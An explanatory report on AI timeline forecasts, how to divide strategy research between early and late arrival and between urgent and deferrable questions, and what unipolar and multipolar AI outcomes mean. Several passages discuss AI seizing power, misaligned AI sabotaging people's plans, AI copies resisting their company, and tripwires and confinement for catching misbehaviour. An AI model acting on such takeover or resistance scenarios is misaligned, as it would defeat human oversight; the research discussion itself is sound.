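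Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, came to nearly the opposite view in November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. They call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. If their estimates are right, nearly all research effort should go to urgent work.

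They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. They attribute a speedup of 1.7 times to AI itself. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. Cotra explains that a doubled pace implies a much larger boost to researchers, because AI progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. On simple assumptions, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before, which takes four to nine times as much labour. As the easy ideas run out, the figure rises to perhaps ten. But METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to interpret the evidence, so a forecast that rests mainly on this finding could change again quickly.

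Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since both groups describe AI that can do nearly all non-physical work. The panel also answered about six months before METR published its findings, and the panel's near-term forecasts already looked too slow. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

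Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern across 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd, who is on the panel and expected faster progress than most of its members, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

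Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in a different survey with the results. Forecasters expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7 percent, but they underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

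The errors are a good reason to give early arrival more weight than the panel's medians do. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, doubling the relative probability of early arrival from 0.22 to 0.44 doubles the answer, from 3.3 to 6.6. But the errors don't show that arrival will come earlier by the same proportion. The panel's definition requires success in every office job, and the economic forecasts, which were closest to that definition, were the ones that held up.

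Individual forecasters also revise their estimates in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a LessWrong post, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A project that takes five years to produce results can't be redesigned every time a forecast changes.

### Dividing the work

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues against choosing between early and late arrival. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of years, and most of them give wide ranges themselves. In March 2026 Kokotajlo, well known for expecting AI soon, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but still gave a 10 percent chance of it taking more than 25 years. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away.

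A government faced with a wide range of possible arrival dates can't simply choose the one it finds most convenient. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord compares this to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, because a year is too short to build defences. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which will help only if the second group is right.

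Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns gives a rough idea of how to divide the effort. Suppose researchers have 100 units of work to allocate today. If AI arrives early, only the units they set aside for early arrival will help. If it arrives late, the remaining units will help, and later researchers will add *F* more. Assume too that success matters equally in both cases and that present work is equally relevant to both. With a probability *p* of early arrival, researchers should put *x* units into preparing for it, where

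*p* / *x* = (1 − *p*) / (100 + *F* − *x*), so *x* = *p* × (100 + *F*)

up to the limit of 100. All the work, present and future, is in effect shared out by probability, but today's researchers have to supply the whole of the early share.

| Chance of early arrival | Units for early arrival if *F* = 0 | If *F* = 100 | If *F* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 percent | 20 | 40 | 100 |
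| 50 percent | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Ord gives about a 20 percent chance of transformative AI within five years. Lifland and colleagues give a range centered on 50 percent for the period before 2028. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about 20 percent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), which is consistent with 5 percent for the next few years. Even at 5 percent, a quarter of today's work should go to preparing for early arrival if the field will grow a lot.

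The table leaves out the growth that some slow projects produce. Founding an organisation, training students or writing a book can have large effects that take years to appear. Ord, who helped to found the charity Giving What We Can in 2009, reports that more than 10,000 people have joined it since. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a substantial impact. If there is a 20 percent chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. A book that would otherwise do twice as much good as the best urgent project is then still worth 1.6 times as much as that project. With a 65 percent chance of arriving too late, it would be worth only 0.7 times as much. Anyone who accepts the high end of the range from Lifland and colleagues should therefore drop many slow projects that Ord would keep.

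Deciding which arrival dates to plan for depends on more than their probability. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability that AI arrives at a given time from leverage, the expected impact of a given strategy if it does. Ord accepts that work on early arrival has special advantages, since it is more concrete, more neglected, and prepares for the period when society is least ready. Late arrival offers different opportunities. He thinks trying to build a European alternative to American AI makes no sense if AI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

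Plans for late arrival also have to work in a world that has changed. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, different companies may lead AI, and China may have built its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Ord therefore puts less trust in strategies that depend on who is in charge today.

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought that fear of looking foolish kept people away from work on early arrival. By March 2026 Ord thought governments still did too little of this work, but suspected that people already working on AI risk were doing too much of it and too little on slower projects. METR's November findings weaken the case for that suspicion because they raise the probability of early arrival.

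Ord thinks people can specialise in part of the range, as long as they don't all choose the same part. An engineer already working at an AI company is well placed to work on the next two years, while a student who is good at founding organisations may do more good by preparing for the 2040s.

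## Which questions can wait until AI can help answer them

Some questions about advanced AI may not need an answer from today's researchers. Suppose a researcher spends 2027 working out how rival powers should divide distant galaxies. If AI can do that kind of research by 2032, it may produce a better answer in an afternoon, long before anyone needs one. The researcher would have done more good by spending the year on a question that somebody has to settle in 2028.

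Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, posted this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 February 2026 as *Which questions can't we punt?* ("punt" means put off). Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar co-wrote the post.

### The argument for postponing

1. There are more open questions about AI strategy than today's researchers can answer.
2. At some point AI, together with growing human interest in the subject, will multiply the capacity for this research many times over.
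3. Many decisions about very advanced AI will fall due only after that point.
4. Work done now on those decisions will then be a tiny part of the total, so it could be worth orders of magnitude less than work that helps people sooner.

Researchers today should therefore concentrate on decisions that people must make before AI can help, and on making that help available sooner or more effective.

The first step is hard to dispute because the field is so small. The fourth step depends on diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model uses a logarithmic curve, so a hundredfold increase in later work cuts the value of an extra year of work now to about a hundredth of what it would otherwise be.

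The third step is easier to doubt. Lizka and colleagues assume that AI progress will be fairly continuous, with small transformations coming before the corresponding big ones. If so, AI would be able to help people plan for superintelligence before superintelligence exists. Later researchers would also see the problem more clearly because it would be closer. Ord gave this as the reason to wait in his 2014 essay.

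Researchers should keep postponing whatever can wait after AI starts to help, because even during very rapid progress, waiting a little longer would bring more and better AI labour. They should often still make a quick first attempt at a postponed question, in case they have misjudged its deadline.

### Where the early period ends

The post calls the time before this help arrives the early period. It ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level, to allow time for the new capacity to produce results. Lizka and colleagues guess that this will take five years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15. Counting from the date of the post, that means early 2031, or anywhere from August 2027 to early 2041.

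Another possible line between "before" and "after" is the point when AI becomes good at strategy research. Where it falls relative to the other lines is uncertain. It could come after mass unemployment and the full automation of AI research, or it may come soon, when not much else has changed. The line is also hard to observe, because a hundred times as many reports would not necessarily contain a hundred times as much insight.

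The post lists five groups of questions to keep working on:

- Understanding the early period: which abilities will AI gain first, and which institutions will still matter?
- Preparing for early challenges: could AI seize power, or help people to seize it, before superintelligence exists?
- Looking ahead: what state should the world be in when the early period ends, and which earlier choices will be hard to reverse?
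- Exploring levers: which kinds of work should people automate first, and how should AI systems behave in the near future?
- Clarifying foundations: what sort of thing is an AI system, and do the familiar accounts of AI risk cover the most important cases?

The authors doubt that anyone can reason reliably backwards from the very distant future, through several eras of change, to a decision in 2027. They suggest looking ahead only to about the point when the world economy has grown a hundredfold.

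They argue that a researcher should assume a later question can wait unless there is a specific reason to work on it now. That a whole area is important and neglected is not reason enough, because an important area can still contain many questions with no early deadline.

| Area | Could wait | Worth some work now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI | Rules for weaker AI systems |
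| Aligning superintelligence (making it pursue the goals people intend) | Plans that assume it appears in a world much like today's | Making earlier AI safe enough to trust with later problems |
| Coups | Defences against coups that need much stronger AI | Nearer threats, and coalitions against later ones |
| Space | How to divide galaxies and enforce the division | Useful concepts, and some study of what may happen sooner |
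| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond when AI systems report on their own states | When AI systems might matter morally, and cheap precautions |
| Deals with AI | Which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal instead of sabotaging people's plans | Whether AI that can make deals will arrive before people need them |

Space governance shows why the table needs two columns. Decisions about dividing galaxies can surely wait, but those about access to orbit may be more urgent. A November 2026 podcast from Forethought discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. An article by Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, which Forethought published that October, discusses whether a first mover could lock everyone else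 out. Such a lockout would depend more on rockets than on superintelligence, so the deadline for preventing it could fall in the early period.

### How much the prospect of AI help should count

In the comments under the post, Ord accepted that the argument works for topics certain to receive over 100 times as much work before anyone needs the answer. Nobody can be certain of this for most topics, because the company where AI progress is fastest may not use its systems for strategy, AI may improve more slowly at strategy than at engineering, or the decision that depends on the answer may come earlier than people expected.

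Let *q* be the chance that a hundredfold increase in work arrives in time, and suppose that otherwise no extra work arrives. The value of a unit of work done today, as a fraction of its value if no increase were possible, is

(1 − *q*) + *q* / 100

This is about a half when *q* is 50 percent and about a tenth when *q* is 90 percent. Almost all of the remaining value comes from futures in which AI doesn't help.

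The next table also shows how a whole research field should divide 100 units of work between two equally important questions, one that has to be answered soon and one that may be able to wait. It assumes logarithmic returns, for which Ord shows that the second question should get (1 − *q*) times as much work as the first.

| Chance that later work makes present work redundant | Value of a unit of present work | Units for the urgent question | Units for the question that may wait |
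|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 percent | 0.51 | 67 | 33 |
| 75 percent | 0.26 | 80 | 20 |
| 90 percent | 0.11 | 91 | 9 |

Even at 90 percent, the question that may wait gets 9 units. This is more than the cheap first attempt that the post recommends.

The prospect of AI help is one of several factors in an individual's choice of project. Ord notes that a person's best project in one area is quite often more than twice as good as their best project in another. Suppose a space lawyer could do 3 units of good on space governance and 1 unit on urgent questions. A 50 percent chance of AI help reduces the value of the space project to about 1.5 units, so the lawyer should stay with it. A 90 percent chance reduces it to about 0.3, so the lawyer should switch.

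Ord noted that the all-or-nothing assumption might affect the result, but adding a middle case does not change it much. If the total work on a question is equally likely to stay the same, grow tenfold or grow a hundredfold, the value of present work is (1 + 0.1 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.37, and nine-tenths of that comes from the case with no growth. The same pattern appears in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model when future resources are uncertain.

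Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but objected to treating the chance of AI help as a simple discount. Work on a late question matters mainly in futures without timely AI help, so he argued that researchers should think about those futures specifically. They would probably be worse than futures with AI help, but present work might have more or less leverage in them. At *q* = 90 percent, present work is worth about 0.3 if its leverage in futures without help is three times the usual, and about 0.04 if it is a third. Cotton-Barratt was unsure which is closer. He added that researchers may also be able to make timely help more likely.

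Ord granted that this is technically the correct way to do the calculation, but was unsure how much difference it makes. The approach is easiest to apply once a project has begun. For example, someone writing about how to govern space settlements can write for readers who will have no brilliant AI adviser. Ord strongly agreed with trying to influence whether AI help comes.

They still disagree, mainly about how high *q* can reasonably go. Cotton-Barratt thinks it can exceed 90 percent for some questions. He argues that if technology advances enormously in every direction, some goals will be far harder than others, and the easier ones will be trivial by the time people can achieve the hardest. He compares this to predicting before the industrial revolution that people would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon.

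That prediction would have been right. Governments had agreed on the Outer Space Treaty by 1967, two years before the first landing. But the same person could have made the same prediction about nuclear weapons, which the United States used in war three weeks after the first test, before most of the thinking about nuclear strategy had been done. General progress made both technologies possible, but it left little time to plan for nuclear weapons.

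Cotton-Barratt also argued that current AI could already power useful strategy tools and that many people will want to build them, so it is reasonable to assume by default that help will arrive in time. He would commit "a chunk" of the field's effort to that assumption, but not all of it. Ord replied that a few questions could pass 90 percent, but not many. People outside the AI companies may lack access to the best tools. They may also need an answer well before the decision, because the public and politicians need time to get used to an idea.

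METR's November findings somewhat strengthen Ord's side of this dispute. If AI research speeds up first, the decisions about superintelligence may come before AI is any good at strategy. The post makes an exception for very fast takeoffs, and that exception now deserves more weight than it did in February.

### Can AI do strategic research?

Forecasting is the part of strategy with the best evidence. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

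Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, far more than the best ten bots did. Adding more AI researchers may not improve strategic research either, so their number would be a poor measure of its capacity.

A second comparison gives similar results. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. In July 2026 an AI system ranked above the median superforecaster on these questions for the first time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its lead was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The institute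 also had to extrapolate superforecasters' current performance, because it had last collected their predictions in 2024.

Contests of this kind use questions whose answers are known within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. But nobody will publish the correct answer to which checks on government power will fail once AI does much of a government's work. Lizka and colleagues themselves think good forecasts of single quantities are not enough to decide where to intervene.

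Mathematics is further ahead, partly because mistakes are easier to find. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and human experts can judge an ordinary proof fairly quickly. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems and 24 hours each. Thirty reviewers graded the solutions in two days and found that the best system had solved nine. It explained its work less well, and a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition.

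This difference may continue as AI improves. James Tillman of Forethought expects AI to gain more from extra computing power on tasks where small steps forward are easy to recognise, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. AI may later learn to recognise subtler progress, which would spread the gains to other subjects.

AI alignment research is a closer comparison for strategy, because much of it also requires judgement. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides it into running experiments, conceptual work such as deciding what "aligned" should mean, and directly making a particular system more aligned. Current AI is best suited to running experiments. Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although it is often the hardest part of an experimental project. AI might therefore be able to run many experiments before it can choose a good measure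 of success.

Unreliable help from AI could be worse than none. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but disastrously misleading safety assessments even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Much of the research consists of "fuzzy tasks", which are hard for people to supervise. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives one reason for hope. Companies have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate hard-to-check work, because they need to do so to automate other kinds of work too. But Carlsmith warns that the solution could come too late in an intelligence explosion.

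Checking also limits how much the capacity for research can grow. Suppose AI can write 100 reports in the time a person takes to write one, but checking each report takes a person a tenth as long as writing one. People who only check reports can check ten in the time it used to take to write one, so their capacity grows tenfold, well short of the hundredfold increase that ends the early period. Reliable automated checking would remove this limit, which makes it one of the most useful things for today's researchers to work on.

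People may lose the benefit of doing the work themselves when they hand it to AI, even if the output is good. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes tools that would give anyone forecasts, scenarios and political analysis on demand. An experienced scenario planner replied that the main value of scenario planning often comes from getting the relevant people to think about the future together. Officials who only read the finished scenarios could lose the skill of thinking through the future, and would be more likely to accept whatever options the AI gave them.

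### What should not wait

Some decisions must be made long before they take effect. A commenter on the post gave the example of biological monitoring and defence. If, say, a network for detecting new diseases takes four years to build and the world needs it by 2031, governments must decide by 2027, and excellent AI advice in 2030 will be too late. AI may greatly speed up strategy, which is almost entirely thinking, but construction, regulation and manufacturing have delays of their own. Researchers should therefore set the deadline for a decision by counting back from the date when people need the finished project.

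Another commenter accepted that most detailed questions about AI welfare can wait, but argued for working now to prevent bad norms from becoming permanent. If companies, courts and customers spend ten years treating AI systems as ordinary property, they may be unwilling to change even if later research shows that some of those systems can suffer. Small precautions would do little harm if the concern turns out to be mistaken. The post also keeps questions about choices that are hard to reverse among those to work on now.

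Later research will also depend on today's concepts. Lizka and colleagues think AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones. Suppose researchers think of each AI system as a single agent with fixed goals, but the danger actually comes from large groups of people and machines that nobody fully controls. Doing a hundred times as much research under that assumption would mostly repeat the mistake. One commenter doubted that such foundational work is worth doing now, because it is slow and hard to evaluate, but those are also reasons to expect AI to be late in helping with it.

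Building a coalition takes time that AI cannot easily shorten. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) examines the idea that humanity should think carefully about its values before making irreversible choices. MacAskill suggested in 2018 that this might take 10,000 years, while some people now expect AI to reduce it to weeks or months. Torges replies that AI can greatly speed up learning facts, but people change their values at a human pace. If a treaty needs the support of voters in several countries, its advocates can't wait for AI to find the ideal wording before seeking that support.

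Some postponable work may also be worth doing as practice. Researchers who have studied a question themselves should be better at judging an AI system's answer, just as a manager who has done a job usually hires better people for it. The commenter who made this point also wondered whether Forethought should do strategy at all, or put everything into making the handover to AI go well. Practising on these questions and preparing for the handover largely overlap, so the two aims conflict less than they seem to.

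### Lengthening the time for AI help

Postponing a question is safer if there is a longer gap between useful AI advice and the decisions that depend on it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit that could lengthen this gap. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a pause but wants AI companies to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. Under the proposal, a company with a significantly more capable new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.

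Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that superintelligence would be delayed by about four months. They explain that the delay wouldn't be longer because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from models built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

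How people use the new model during the delay may matter more for strategic research than how long the delay lasts. The proposed rule restricts using the model to make AI more capable, so a company could still use it to study treaties or safety plans. If research capacity had already reached 100 times today's level, a 126-day delay would allow about 34 years of work at the present rate, although some of that work would have to happen in sequence. If AI were still poor at strategy, the delay would add only four months of ordinary research.

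Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He doubts that the United States can make the risk very small by slowing down on its own. He thinks this would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

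## One dominant power or several: what the distinction counts

Researchers who discuss unipolar and multipolar outcomes can be counting countries, companies or AI systems, and they often don't specify which. Lifland counts countries when he concludes that the United States and China would probably have to slow down together. Someone who counted companies would find several American ones competing with each other, and someone who counted AI systems might find millions of copies at work.

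### Singletons and decisive advantages

Much of this research starts from two of Bostrom's concepts. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

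A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. A moral code under which followers favour one another could also produce one. Once enough people and AI systems follow it, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone if followers can check who complies. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

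All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no participant wants, but they don't have to control daily life. Bostrom compares some of them to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue very different goals.

In 2014 Bostrom added the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A power can have such an advantage without using it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten or launch a first strike to keep its monopoly. Others proposed using the bomb as a bargaining chip to create a strong world government. The United States launched no such strike, but in 1946 it tried a version of the second idea. Under the Baruch Plan, it offered to give up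 its nuclear monopoly to an international agency under the United Nations in which no country would have a veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and no singleton formed. A singleton can also form when nobody has a decisive strategic advantage, for example through a treaty.

It is hard to tell who had a decisive advantage, even decades later. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the concept, Grace (2014) found it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world with its early atomic bombs, but noted that a small group inside the country could hardly have done so. Another participant doubted that even the United States could have, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

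The division also leaves out outcomes in which no power remains. If an AI system wiped out humanity and destroyed itself in the same attack, the outcome would be neither unipolar nor multipolar.

### Systems, companies or states

The vocabulary comes from international relations, where the powers are states. As the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Are We Still Counting Tanks?* explains, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the most influential use of it in 1979. Waltz classified the international system by how capabilities are distributed among states, much as economists classify markets as monopolies, duopolies or oligopolies. An EA Forum (2021) entry on polarity notes that "multipolar" strictly means more than two powers, but that some writers use it for any number above one. Most writers on AI follow the looser usage.

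Dominant powers are difficult to count even when only states qualify. Some of the analysts the Munich Security Conference discusses consider today's world unipolar, and think that people who call it multipolar confuse potential power with realised power. Others see a new bipolar era, with the United States and China as the only superpowers.

Writers on AI also count market actors, AIs and other agents. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes a possible "multipolar AI market", in which one or two actors would find it harder to dominate the industry. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* calls a scenario multipolar if no single AI or agent takes over the world.

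These counts can differ for the same future. Suppose that in 2032 one American company supplies nearly all advanced AI. It runs two million copies of a model to negotiate contracts, do research and manage factories for its customers. China does not use the company's AI and has enough nuclear weapons to resist American pressure.

| Unit | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 2 million | Multipolar |
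| AI companies | 1 | Unipolar |
| States | At least 2 | Multipolar |

The right count depends on who can override whom. If the company can shut down or retrain any copy, the copies are not separate powers. If the American government can take over the company, the company is not an independent power either, and the powers to count are states. If the copies share a goal and could resist the company together, they amount to a single AI power. Bostrom, drawing on the researcher Carl Shulman, called such a group a superorganism. Its members need not be copies of one another, but all must be fully committed to the same goal.

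Economists have a simple measure of concentration that shows how much the unit matters. If each competitor *i* has a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of the market, the effective number of competitors is

*N* = 1 / (*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + *s*<sub>3</sub><sup>2</sup> + …)

Suppose four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the world's computing power for AI. The squares of their shares add up to 0.30, so *N* is about 3.3 and the distribution looks multipolar. If the three largest companies are American and the smallest is Chinese, the national shares are 90 and 10 percent. The squares of those shares add up to 0.82, so *N* is about 1.2 and the same distribution looks nearly unipolar when counted by country.

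Such a figure is useful only if it measures the right thing. A country with 10 percent of the computing power may still be impossible to override if it has a large nuclear arsenal.

### A matter of degree

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a 2025 Foresight Institute post, described polarity as a spectrum. At one extreme, a global authority controls a single superintelligent system and keeps order through strict surveillance. At the other, AI agents, people and hybrids of the two cooperate through shared norms, institutions and technical protocols. A handful of governments with nationalised AI projects would fall in between.

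*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) further divides multipolar outcomes by the number of AI systems. A few might compete in a fairly stable balance, like an oligopoly, or an almost unlimited number might interact in a market economy or in a harsher struggle for survival. The number affects how researchers can study them, because game theory can model the moves of three rivals directly, but this becomes impractical with millions.

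A spectrum is more realistic than two categories, but it combines at least two different things, the number of powers and how well they cooperate. For example, a million AI agents under one enforceable body of law cooperate far better than two hostile AI empires.

In the second case, the definitions overlap. If every agent in the Foresight Institute's decentralised network follows the same norms, and the network can enforce them against anyone, the network meets Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The same future could then be at the multipolar end of the spectrum and still count as unipolar. Researchers who disagree about such a future should first check whether they disagree about how it would work or only about what to call it.

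The Foresight Institute has a stake in the subject because it funds projects that aim at multipolar futures. But it complains that few people have worked out what a good multipolar future would look like, and that is easy to check. The post itself has only a few starting points.

### When to count

*Paths to singleton* treats a singleton as very likely to last once it exists, but says a multipolar outcome could either persist or eventually produce a singleton. Bostrom described three ways that transition could happen.

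A second technological leap could leave one power dominant where there had been several. Suppose two projects reach superintelligence three days apart, too close together for either to dominate at first. If their systems do research a thousand times faster than people, a three-day lead equals 3,000 days of human research, or about eight years. A breakthrough in weapons or AI design during those three days could give the leader a decisive advantage. The lead would matter much less if spying and copying had sped up as much as research.

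Organisations may also grow until one of them covers the world. Large organisations today lose much of their effort to office politics, supervision and conflicts of interest. A state with an army and civil service of perfectly loyal AI systems would have few of these problems, so it could expand much further before its size made it inefficient.

Finally, the powers may agree to unite. A weapons treaty needs enforcement, and an agency that can enforce it against the strongest signatory can also overrule all the others. Bostrom argues that such an agency would in effect be a singleton. A world that was multipolar when the powers signed the treaty would then become unipolar once the agency was working.

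A forecast of whether the world will be unipolar or multipolar therefore needs a date. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that several powers emerge when advanced AI arrives, and a 50 percent chance that those powers later unite. The chance of a unipolar outcome is 20 percent at first and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent in the end. Someone who predicts a multipolar world and someone who predicts a unipolar one could both be using these figures, but for different dates.

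### What the multipolar branch asks

AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* shows what kind of research the division produces. Its three parts contain 31 projects, in no order of priority, that participants suggested at a workshop in January 2015.

The questions about paths to multipolar outcomes mostly concern one developer's lead over another. One is how far ahead the best team usually is, and how often the lead changes, if AI is like other software. Another is whether progress in AI has come smoothly or in sudden jumps. Sudden jumps would make it easier for one developer to leave the others behind. Another research project is to work out how predictions should change if the military, industry or universities do most of the AI development.

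The next questions are about life in a multipolar world. One is whether democracy could survive if people can create new agents quickly and cheaply. In a city with a million voters, a company that created two million digital citizens overnight could win every election if each of them had a vote. Another is whether people could keep their investments while AI systems live through what would feel to them like millions of years of history. The participants suggested studying how often owners have lost their property in the past.

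The part on safety covers three questions. The first is whether familiar precautions, such as confining an AI system or setting tripwires that detect misbehaviour, would still work when many people have such systems. The second is whether competition would favour AI systems that pursue goals of their own over systems that do not. The third is whether methods for controlling nuclear and biological weapons could be applied to AI.

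The list marks projects as "concrete" when they already have fairly specific questions and workable methods. Seven of the nine projects on paths have this mark, as do three of the nine on safety. Only one of the thirteen projects on what would happen has it, along with two smaller questions within another project. Researchers at the workshop evidently had a much clearer idea of how to study the path to a multipolar world than how to study what would happen in one.

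### What the unipolar branch asks

The two branches need different methods. Bostrom argued in 2014 that predictions of a singleton's behaviour can be based on little besides the laws of physics, the singleton's final goals, and intermediate goals that almost any powerful agent would find useful, such as acquiring resources. With several powers, their interactions limit what each can do, so economics, game theory and the theory of evolution can help.

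A unipolar agenda therefore concentrates on the goals of the dominant power. If that power is an AI system, the main technical task is to align it, because no rival could correct a misaligned one afterwards. If people control the system, researchers also need to ask who those people are and what limits them. Aligning the system with the wrong person can make the outcome worse, since it could give a dictator an army that never disobeys.

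*The value of moral diversity* describes several ways in which control could become concentrated. People in AI companies or governments could use AI to stage a coup. Automation could shift wealth from workers to owners of capital, who are far fewer. One country could come to dominate the world, leaving power with its citizens or its rulers. Each of these requires different safeguards. Rules on who may give orders to military AI would help prevent a coup but would not stop wealth from concentrating.

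| | Unipolar agenda | Multipolar agenda |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers try to predict | The goals of the dominant power | How the powers affect one another |
| Main technical task | Align one system | Make systems with different owners cooperate |
| Main political task | Limit whoever controls the system | Reach agreements that rivals will keep |

### One or many people, one or many AI systems

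The word "multipolar" leaves unclear whether there are several people or several AI systems. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count the two separately. They treat the use of AI as people delegating tasks to AI systems, and distinguish four cases by whether one or several people delegate to one or several systems. A company or government counts as one person if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one.

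| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person or organisation | A hospital uses one system to plan its operations | A company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
| Several people or organisations | An international committee supervises one powerful system | Rival states each run their own systems |

They call AI systems separate if each has fast connections between its own sensors, processors and actuators but much slower connections to the others. By this standard, the two million copies in the earlier example are many systems, even if they all serve one company. The opposite case is an international project in which several owners share a single AI system. That could be a unipolar outcome even though no single government is in charge.

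In each case people need to be able to understand what the AI will do, tell it what they want, and regain control when understanding and instructions fail. All three become harder as numbers grow. For example, a command that safely shuts down one AI system may be dangerous if every system obeys it at once, just as a hospital can cope when one doctor takes a sick day but not when all of them do.

Critch and Krueger argue that a situation with one person and one AI system will not last, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders will want a share in any powerful system, and its creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own systems. So if researchers learn to make one AI system serve one person well, the world may soon contain many such systems serving people who disagree.

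Safety research on single AI systems helps researchers understand groups of them, but it can also lead companies to release systems before anyone understands how they will interact. This makes the research's overall effect harder to judge. As an example of harmful interaction, Critch and Krueger cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which automated trading programs belonging to competing firms helped cause. They also cite a hopeful example, the 1987 agreement among governments to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, reached only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They don't predict which example AI will resemble, but think it wise to prepare for the worse one.

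Of the 29 research directions they describe, 12 are about one person with one AI system and only four are about several people with several systems. They list each direction under the simplest case it applies to, so much of the work on single systems is also meant to help with groups. The smaller number therefore doesn't mean they consider the last case less important.

The grid is more precise about numbers than "unipolar" and "multipolar", but it doesn't measure power. A billion people with a billion AI assistants belong in the bottom right-hand cell. But if one company supplies all the assistants and can change them with a software update, it may have more power than all its customers combined.

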